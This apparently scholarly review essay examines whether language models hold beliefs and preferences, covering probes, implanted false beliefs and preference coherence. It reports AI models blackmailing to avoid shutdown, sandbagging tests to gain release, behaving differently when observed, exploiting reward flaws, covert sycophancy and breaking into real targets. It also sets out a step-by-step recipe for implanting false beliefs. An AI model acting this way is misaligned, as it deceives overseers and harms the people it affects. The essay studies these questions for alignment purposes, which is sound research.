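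The argument assumes that the model answers in separate conversations. Goldstein accepts that a model which can see its earlier choices might make later ones consistent with them, much as Filbry and colleagues found with probabilities. The argument also assumes that the model's probabilities for different answers reflect one set of probabilities for the rankings, and that no single ranking dominates. If one ranking had a probability above 0.5, the more likely answer in every comparison would match that ranking, so no cycle could occur.

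Goldstein defends the last assumption by arguing that text contains many opinions, so a model trained to predict it should spread its probability among them. He adds that developers penalise extreme predictions during training. But most models then undergo reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the results of what they write. Goldstein calls this irrelevant, because such a model still assigns a probability to each possible next word and uses those probabilities to choose one.

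That reply seems to overlook reinforcement learning, which keeps the mechanism for choosing words but changes what the probabilities are for. If a model were trained on trading games and rewarded for the money it had at the end, paying three fees to get back to B would lower its reward. Training would therefore push it towards a consistent ranking, regardless of how often people in the original text preferred C to A. A network that produces probabilities for words could still work out which option is best and give that answer a probability of 99%.

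Such a model would still not be perfectly coherent if it picked its answers at random according to those probabilities. If it had a 99% chance of following its ranking in each of three separate choices, it would produce a cycle about 1% of the time, and with the probabilities in the table it would do so 28% of the time. The near-rational agent that Yamin and colleagues defined also occasionally produces cycles, even though it has a utility function and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Goldstein mentions such agents but leaves open whether they could describe language models. If they can, a model may be exploitable in principle and still have desires that predict most of what it does.

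Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee coherence either. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some of the original spread of opinions. The rewards also cover only certain tasks, so a model might learn to trade sensibly and still have no settled view about alligators.

Goldstein later co-authored *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often models' choices form cycles. It had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models' choices formed cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. Some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, which can cause cycles. Excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.60. For a set of professional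 tasks, the same exclusion left no clear trend.

The study also found preferences that developers probably didn't intend. Models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, like alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids such a question doesn't have to flatter anyone. But most users never offer a model a choice of questions, so it is less clear how this preference would affect an ordinary conversation.

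### Whether preferences carry over to other behaviour

How well models' stated values match their choices depends heavily on whether they may stay neutral. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' values in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could give a neutral answer about their values, the preferences they still stated matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered that it depended or that the options were equal, and the match fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a preference when it would rather not choose.

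Games provide another test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) inferred preferences from models' answers to questions and used them to predict the outcomes of several games. The comparison covered only the final round, so that planning for later rounds couldn't affect the result. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive.

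In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people of a nationality it favoured, and sometimes one it had ranked low.

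Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models doing the work to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were capable of doing better.

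Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that a model will act to bring those outcomes about. This is a serious problem for predicting an agent's behaviour from its ranking of world states. But the result is ambiguous in the same way as the screening decision, because a model might want the outcome but not believe that the sponsor exists or that a better essay would make any difference. The models did produce worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the outcome altogether. However, they may have been responding to the mention of harm, as they do when they refuse a dangerous request.

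Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive it. Perhaps a preference affects whether a model keeps going more than it affects the quality of a single essay. An experimenter could check this by testing persistence and essay quality with the same models and recipients, and by asking each model beforehand how likely it thought it was that the donation would be paid.

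## Reading beliefs from a network and changing them by training

Zhou and Ackerman's models may not have cared about the outcomes they were offered, or may not have believed that a better essay would lead to them. Behaviour often leaves this sort of doubt. Researchers with access to a model's network can also look for a belief in its internal activity, or train the model to believe something new and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

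### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that receives only some of the numbers a model's layers produce for the words of a sentence. To train one, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and usually take the numbers for the last word at a late layer, because only the last word's numbers can reflect the whole sentence. The probe turns these numbers into a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers adjust it until its scores match the labels.

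The simplest probes multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. We can picture the weights as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, where true statements lie further along that direction than false ones. If the probe also does well on new statements, the network must contain information that separates true statements from false ones.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects, tested them on statements about another, and reported good results. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. At one layer, the probe classified 82% of scientific statements correctly after training only on other subjects. Its accuracy fell to 37% on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". That is worse than guessing, which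 is what we would expect if adding "not" rarely changed the probe's classification.

Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 57%. More varied training data would probably help, but they don't think it would be enough, because researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence. That excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about economics. Nearly all the true statements that remain are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that tracks popularity instead of truth could therefore score well, and researchers wouldn't notice until they tested it on claims that most people get wrong.

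Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who accurately forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys the shares that are forecast to fall. Similarly, a probe can use information in a network to produce a correct answer that doesn't affect what the model does.

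### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. If a model represents a statement as true, it should represent the statement's negation as false. They therefore searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values, whichever of the two is true. If the probe gives the statement a score of *p*⁺ and the negation a score of *p*⁻, the search tries to minimise

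(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The other term stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two scores of 0.5 give 0.25.

This formula can't recover degrees of belief. It gives a penalty of 0.16 to scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 to scores of 0.99 and 0.01, so the search favours extreme scores even if the model is unsure. At best, it identifies which statements a model takes to be true.

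The method often classified more than 80% of statements correctly, and it was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model might represent the truth internally while writing something else. But accuracy was 62% on the only model in the study with the type of architecture that chatbots use.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, the probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though their penalties were very low. At one layer, the average score was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one, so the probe there was detecting negation. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and adjusted the numbers to hide which statements were negated, but the adjustment didn't work here.

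A better adjustment might, but other properties would still satisfy the formula. For example, "most people believe this" gives opposite values to "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and its negation, even if most people are wrong about the wall. We should expect beliefs to be consistent between a statement and its negation, but many things that aren't the model's beliefs are consistent in this way too.

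### Four standards for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) draws on these failures to set four standards for calling an internal signal a belief. A signal can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal matches the truth on questions the model should be able to answer | Signals for style or topic that have little to do with truth |
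| Coherence | The signal reverses under negation, survives rewording and covers combined statements | Signals that ignore the word "not" or depend on phrasing |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works in every subject | Signals that track truth about cities but not about numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the signal when it decides what to write | Information in the network that has no effect on the output |

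The accuracy requirement allows for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare reading a model's beliefs to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. Once she understands the language, she can discover the speaker's mistakes about monetary policy. Researchers would likewise calibrate a probe on easy questions and then use it to find a model's errors.

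They require uniformity partly for convenience. If a network tracked truth differently for every subject, a probe trained on cities would be no use for finding out what the model believes about a job applicant. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which the direction for truth differed even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that later researchers concluded that models have two such directions, one that generalises to new topics and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily mix the two, which may be what happened in the early experiments.

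Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to look inside the network partly because they thought behaviour revealed too little. They wrote that one can offer a model a bet, but the model can't collect its winnings and might not want them. Smolin and Wilder's experiments have since weakened that reason, because capable models bet largely in line with a single inferred belief. Researchers could now check whether a probe's reading matches the belief inferred from a model's bets.

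### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the representation and watching the output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If the experimenter shifts its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true towards false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation. But the experimenter may not know what change to expect without knowing the model's aims, because a model can use accurate beliefs either to tell the truth or to lie.

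Anthropic has reported interventions of this kind with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's later words and lists the words it favours. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. This resembles how one belief affects many answers, although a concept such as "spider" is only part of a belief.

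Another of these experiments comes closer to reading a belief. In a fictional scenario that tests whether a model will blackmail a supervisor, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to those words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. It therefore seems to have refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised that the scenario was invented.

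A probe can also find a signal that barely predicts what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced an earlier step in the model's work with a wrong one, for example by making the result ten times too large, and let the model continue. Given one altered and one unaltered problem, a probe scored the altered one higher more than 98% of the time. The models sometimes recovered from the error, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting when they would.

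The scores may have been high for every altered problem, which would leave little difference between those the model got right and those it got wrong. The models' stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones either. It clustered at the two ends of the scale, and wrong answers were about as common at one end as at the other.

It may be too strong to say that the models knew about the error. Something in the network responded to a number that didn't fit, but a model that continues from a given number may be treating it as part of the problem. Goel and colleagues also tested whether the probe could prevent mistakes. When it flagged an error, they had the model write several continuations and kept the one with the least error-like internal activity. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong. Telling the models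 to check their work made correct answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. These experiments covered only arithmetic and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of such signals.

### Whether internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that methods like these are too fragile to establish what a model believes unless researchers tie them to the model's behaviour across many settings. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent when she defends him in court, but not when she decides whether to lend him money. What she accepts depends on the setting and the stakes, whereas what she believes depends mainly on the evidence.

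An acceptance can guide behaviour in many subjects and be fairly coherent, so an internal signal might do well on all four standards without being a belief. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. A typical probe is trained on lists of true and false sentences, which vary neither. Smolin and Wilder did vary the stakes, and the same inferred number still predicted capable models' choices. This is some reason to think those models were doing more than accepting a claim for the occasion.

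Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field that they generate. Biologists first studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that prey produces much narrower signals. When they tested those signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the instructions, the type of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

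But behavioural tests can also miss deception, because a careful liar would keep its actions consistent with its lies. Yamin and colleagues' theorem implies that no analysis of such a model's reports, decisions and outcomes could expose it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. More behavioural tests might then only show more good behaviour under observation.

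Methods that read a model's internal activity have found beliefs that the model didn't express. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activity. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked these findings by other means.

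This kind of evidence may become more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason was that developers may catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, because more of the thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was that incident investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Lindsey doesn't yet consider the new tools reliable enough for a primary line of defence.

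The blackmail experiment suggests how to combine evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internal activity. Sonnet 4.5 declined to blackmail anyone, and the word "fictional" appeared in its activity, but neither observation showed whether the word affected what the model did. The researchers learned that it did by suppressing the word and seeing the model behave worse.

### Implanting a belief with invented documents

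If beliefs help to produce behaviour, giving a model a new belief should change what it does in predictable ways. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. For example, researchers might use the method to try to make a model believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use 350°F.

1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting arguments and likely consequences.
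2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes ideas for each. It then writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
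4. They train a finished chat model to predict the text of this collection, much as its developers first trained it on real text.

The description of a whole world helps keep the documents consistent on awkward questions, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also wrote system prompts that argued for each claim as convincingly as possible, and used a technique that edits the parts of a network associated with a particular fact. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had nothing to unlearn. The least plausible claims contradicted basic science.

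### How deeply the implanted beliefs went

A model that believed the claim about cakes would use it in related tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, and so did models that had only read a persuasive prompt, but editing the network directly worked poorly.

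Prompted and trained models differed much more under pressure. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The models also had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim was true, and a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while most of the trained models defended it and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. For example, Qwen3-32B considered both baking temperatures, noted that 350°F was common advice, and still chose 450°F.

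The method was much less successful with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model did not hold the claim consistently, so an observer who had seen only one of these answers would have wrongly predicted the other.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true, except the most implausible ones. But it did the same for the prompted models, even though they abandoned the claims under pressure. This result should make us cautious about probes. The probe may have detected what a model was treating as true in the current conversation, which is close to Friedman and Duede's idea of acceptance.

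A stricter test did separate most of the false claims from genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, trained probes specifically to detect the false ones, and tested the probes on subjects left out of their training. The probes missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but detected most of the others.

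A model may still believe the implanted claims even if probes can detect them. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model might also use such traces to work out which of its beliefs were implanted. In their experiments, though, larger models were at least as easy to convince as small ones, and knowing about the technique didn't protect them.

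### One model for any false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires new documents and a new round of training for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in the marked section before each document. In one test, they told the model that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, then asked it to plan a trip to Canada's capital. To pass, the model had to prepare the traveller for high mountains without mentioning that the prompt was its source.

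The original model, Qwen3-8B, passed simple tests of this kind 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts, it passed 65% of the time with facts it hadn't seen, and after 10,000 it passed 86% of the time. The trained model backed down more often when a user was sceptical than a model trained on one particular fact, but the Jacobian lens showed no sign that it was treating the facts as false. In the original model, the lens showed words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" for a false fact, whereas in the trained model a false fact looked much like a true one.

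Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without naming its source. Its scores improved, but they acknowledge that the scores are now harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. The internal readings matter more here than for an ordinary model, since the training directly targeted the behaviour that would otherwise count as evidence.

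Alignment researchers often want to implant a belief about the model's own situation, such as that it isn't being tested. In early trials, putting such claims in the special section didn't clearly change behaviour more than putting them in an ordinary prompt. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed these statements, because it might have gone along with them without believing them.

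### Training on first-person reactions

A model can apparently acquire a belief about itself from training data that hardly ever states it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes what a person notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. They had a language model write brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a given core belief. They used three negative beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites, with about 340 reactions for each.

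They trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They gave each model a questionnaire in which it chose among six responses to a situation, one for each belief. Some questions covered matters the training hadn't, such as why an event had happened. On these, the models chose the response matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

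The researchers also predicted how each belief would affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" to factual questions more often than models trained to believe they were capable. Both groups gave about the same number of right answers when "I don't know" wasn't an option, so the "incapable" models hadn't lost any knowledge. On questions that both groups could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Models trained to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own, as predicted.

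Training models to believe they were unlovable produced no clear evidence of that belief. These models expected others to treat them worse, but only slightly more than models trained on the other negative beliefs did. On the questionnaire, the training increased "worthless" responses more than "unlovable" ones. Clinicians who sorted the responses without knowing the intended answers also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative pair. The training may have failed to instil a distinct belief, or it may have instilled one that the tasks didn't detect.

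Several other measures, including confidence, changed in response to negative beliefs in general. Those measures alone give no reason to prefer the explanation "the model believes it is incapable" to "the model has become gloomy". The "I don't know" result is more informative because, in most of the models, the effect was much larger for the belief that the theory linked to it.

Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses. They didn't test whether evidence of competence would weaken the belief, which Friedman and Duede would want to know. The belief also showed up about as strongly in situations that had little to do with it. But it persisted when the researchers removed the original prompt or told the model it was a helpful assistant, though the effect fell to 44–88% of its original size.

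Training data can teach a model more than a way of speaking. A company that trained a companion chatbot to sound endearingly unsure of itself might find that the chatbot had stopped answering questions it could answer. The company would probably not have predicted this by considering only the wording of the training data, but it might have by asking what a character who talked like that would believe.

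### Aligning a model through its view of itself

If a few hundred reactions can make a model act as though it were incapable, perhaps other training could make it act as though it were honest. One proposal is to train a model on documents that teach it that it is aligned and dislikes lying, in the hope that its desires will come to match what it has learned.

The case for this rests on an analogy with people. Someone usually believes that she values honesty because she does value it, but long thinking of herself as honest can also make her more reluctant to lie. People also seem to rely more on principles they can state when they make large, long-term decisions than when they act spontaneously. If a very capable AI reflected on what to do over years or decades, its view of itself might matter more than the habits it had learned in training.

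Some experiments come close to testing the proposal. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without giving any examples of it. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their specification, a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment, such as models blackmailing engineers in earlier tests to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude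 Why*).

These results make the proposal plausible, but the models' beliefs about themselves may not have produced them. The documents could instead have taught the models what to do in certain situations. Slocum and colleagues implanted only isolated facts, and they note that many safety applications would require implanting whole systems of belief, or beliefs about what is right.

A model that believed it was aligned might also explain away evidence that it was doing harm, much as Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real. Training on documents that describe what honesty requires in difficult cases would probably be safer than training on ones that merely assure the model it is honest. Either way, developers could no longer learn much by asking the model whether it was honest, because the training would have taught it the answer.

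## What follows for alignment if beliefs do not predict behaviour

Wilder warns that if categories such as belief don't usefully describe language models, people's ordinary ways of reasoning about models will fail, and many questions about alignment will be ill-posed, meaning that they have no answer to find. For example, it is ill-posed to ask whether a sundial is lying when it shows the wrong hour, although anyone with a watch can measure its error.

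Wilder is right about questions that mention a model's beliefs. If belief didn't apply to models, asking whether Claude Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real would be like asking the same about the sundial. But we could still ask whether it broke into them, along with most other questions about harm. Developers would mainly lose a way to generalise. If a model did damage because it thought a system was simulated, they can expect similar damage wherever it thinks the same. Without that explanation, they would have to measure the damage separately in every new setting.

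### Four kinds of failure

A model may have no coherent belief about a subject. Suppose a small model is as likely to call a drug safe in pregnancy as unsafe, depending on the wording of the question, and its recommendations follow neither answer. This is the case in which Wilder's questions have no answer. A lie detector has no belief to compare the model's answers with, and nobody can explain the model's advice by saying how risky it thinks the drug is. A pharmacist can still mark each answer right or wrong, and a hospital can still refuse to use the model.

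Alternatively, a model may have a coherent belief but misstate it, for example by always reporting half the risk it believes there is. MASK would compare such a model's statements with the wrong belief, and a doctor who relied on the reported number would misunderstand the model's advice. Researchers could still infer the belief from bets with known payoffs, and could correct the reports if the distortion were consistent. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have a mild form of this problem.

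A belief may also hold only within one conversation. A coding agent might read in a project file that a database is a disposable copy, and treat it that way for the rest of the conversation. A new instance of the model would have no belief about the database, so questioning that instance would not help a tester predict what the agent will delete. But a monitor that follows the agent's conversation can still use the belief to predict the agent's actions, and an engineer can correct the belief by adding a line to that conversation.

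The most worrying possibility is a belief that predicts a model's behaviour in ordinary tasks but not when the model has a reason to mislead. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that a low score makes its release more likely. The same model's bets about kidney disease might be consistent, and a doctor could go on using its reported probabilities, but a safety tester couldn't use them to show that its test scores were honest. Protections that don't need the model's cooperation, such as cutting off its internet access, would still work. Although the observer's method fails in this case, the concept of belief is still needed to explain the low score, because the model does badly on account of what it believes about the test.

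### Judging outputs and measuring reactions

The simplest way to avoid attributing beliefs is to judge what a model writes. For example, Ibrahim and Cheng treat an answer as sycophantic when it follows the user's prompt too closely to serve the user's goal. A developer can judge this from the user's goal and the text, without deciding whether the model meant to flatter. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that mirroring the prompt can also be useful, and cite work that uses it to help people clarify their thinking. A developer could therefore specify when mirroring is welcome and train the model accordingly.

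People can judge false statements in the same way, but only if they know the truth. A fact-checker can catch a model that gives the wrong date for a battle, but if a model reports that it found no security flaws in a million lines of code, the only way to check may be to repeat the work. Judging outputs also does not show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake, which matters because more accurate training data might fix a mistake but not a lie.

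Smith and colleagues mention another approach that doesn't refer to belief, which is to vary how obvious it is that a model is being tested and measure whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an experimenter gives a model 1,000 tasks, each with and without a notice that it is an evaluation. If the model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of tasks with the notice and 12% without it, testing only with the notice would underestimate the rate of shortcuts by a factor of six.

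This measures only the effect of the notice. If the model recognised both versions as tests, it might behave well in both, and the difference would be zero. To write a convincing version, the experimenter has to consider what the model treats as a sign of a test, and that is hard to do without thinking about its beliefs. Smith and colleagues observe that attributions of belief ultimately rest on how a system would behave in other situations. A tester who measured enough of a model's reactions to different signs would know most of what it means, in the modest sense, to say that the model believes it is being tested.

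### Mechanisms and bounded reasoners

Sometimes a lower-level explanation of a model's behaviour is better than either attributing a belief to it or counting its outputs. Smith and colleagues note that models vary in whether they reason about a harmful request or react to a trigger. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, it may be reacting to the word "kill". An engineer who finds the trigger can fix the problem without a theory of what the model thinks about violence.

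Ibrahim and Cheng make a similar argument about false statements. A system trained to produce likely text will sometimes produce text that is likely but false, though the usual word for this, "hallucination", suggests a disordered mind. They cite researchers who used this explanation to predict where models would fail, based on how common a task and its examples are in the training text. A tester using this approach would try rare tasks, which an exam written for people might never include. However, explanations of this kind usually cover one behaviour at a time, so a hospital that knows a model does worse on rare tasks still can't predict which patients the model will send for screening.

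Wilder suggests borrowing concepts that economists developed for people who fall short of perfect rationality. Someone who satisfices takes the first option that is good enough. Someone who is rationally inattentive ignores information that would cost more to process than it is worth. If the chance that a check would prevent a mistake is *p*, the mistake would cost *L*, and checking costs *c*, the check is worthwhile only if

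*p* × *L* > *c*

A check with a 1% chance of preventing a mistake that loses 50 points is worth half a point, so an agent that loses 1 point for each check should skip it. If the mistake would lose 200 points, the agent should check.

Rational inattention might explain why Claude Mythos 5, while working, overlooked evidence that fresh copies recognised easily. A model rewarded mainly for finishing tasks has little reason to look for evidence that it should stop. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the model went ahead just as often when stronger evidence had caught its attention.

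These concepts drop the assumption of an ideal reasoner but keep belief. An inattentive agent still acts on what it takes to be true, but it has looked at less of the evidence. The observer has to estimate how much effort attention takes as well as the agent's beliefs and desires, which makes it easier to explain any behaviour after the fact. To avoid this, a researcher could estimate that effort from one set of decisions and use the estimate to predict another set.

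### Whether to compare models with people

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to explore more approaches that don't start from human beings. To measure how common human comparisons are, they used a small language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a phrase such as "the system". Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of computer science abstracts with at least one sentence where a human pronoun fit better rose from 34% to 40%. Among abstracts about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

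They are more concerned about the assumptions behind these words. One assumption is that a safe model has to reason about human values. They mention control theory as an alternative, which engineers use to keep a machine's output within set limits. Under this approach, good behaviour would mean staying within a specification. Another assumption is that human-like behaviour has human-like causes. Researchers testing whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims may look for expressions of discomfort or hesitation. If the developers trained the model to write like a thoughtful person, those expressions may reveal nothing about its aims.

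To study deception, Ibrahim and Cheng recommend considering whether the model is playing a role, and examining the training data and rewards that taught it to play that role. They advise using this kind of approach alongside human comparisons, which they credit with several advances, including getting models to reason step by step.

That advice seems sensible, but some alternatives carry their own risks. One of their examples is letting a model reason in its internal numbers instead of in words. This may improve its answers, but investigators would lose the written reasoning that often reveals a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues list this kind of reasoning among the developments that could make deception harder to detect. A human-like way of working can be worth keeping because people can supervise it, even if it isn't the most efficient.

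Shanahan recommends that researchers who use words like "believes" repeatedly remind themselves how language models, and the larger systems that contain them, work. A footnote in the follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), refers to the suggestion that people can use human terms more freely if they describe the model as playing a role. A researcher can then say that a character is lying without deciding whether the model has beliefs of its own.

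*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion from a similar idea. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. It therefore recommends reasoning about the assistant's psychology much as one would about a person's. Whether this is good advice depends on how far the assistant's traits occur together as a person's do.

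Wilder proposes a test based on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. The model may infer from the examples what type of character it is, by something like Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that it is playing a malicious character start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to write each bad example. After two examples the odds are about even, and after three they are about 10 to 1. If this account is right, the effect should weaken when the examples are given an innocent reason, such as a teacher's request for samples of faulty code, because a helpful character would then write them too. Wilder notes that models' traits come in human-like bundles but that models don't switch between bundles the way people do, so the comparison with a person may work for one character and fail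 when the character changes.

### A table of answers that misleads people

In reply to proposals to drop the concept of belief, Smith and colleagues argue that it would then be difficult to discuss strategic deception at all, because a strategic deceiver has to be trying to cause a false belief.

One of their own examples challenges this reply. Someone records a chatbot's answers to a vast number of prompts in a table, then deletes the chatbot. When a user types a prompt, a computer looks it up in the table and prints the stored answer. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981.

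Suppose the chatbot sold used cars and denied that a car had been in a crash whenever the buyer seemed unlikely to check. The table would mislead the same buyers, but it stores true and false answers in exactly the same way. A probe trained on some of the false answers therefore couldn't use anything in the table to detect the others, though someone who knew the car's history still could.

A representationalist would deny that the table deceives anyone, since nothing in it represents the crash. We might say that the chatbot deceived people and the table is only a recording. But a buyer who wants to predict the table's answers still does best by assuming that it knows about the crash and wants to make the sale. From that assumption, the buyer can predict that the table will deny the crash to a trusting customer and admit it to a mechanic with the repair records. The buyer couldn't predict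 either answer from a list of the table's past false answers.

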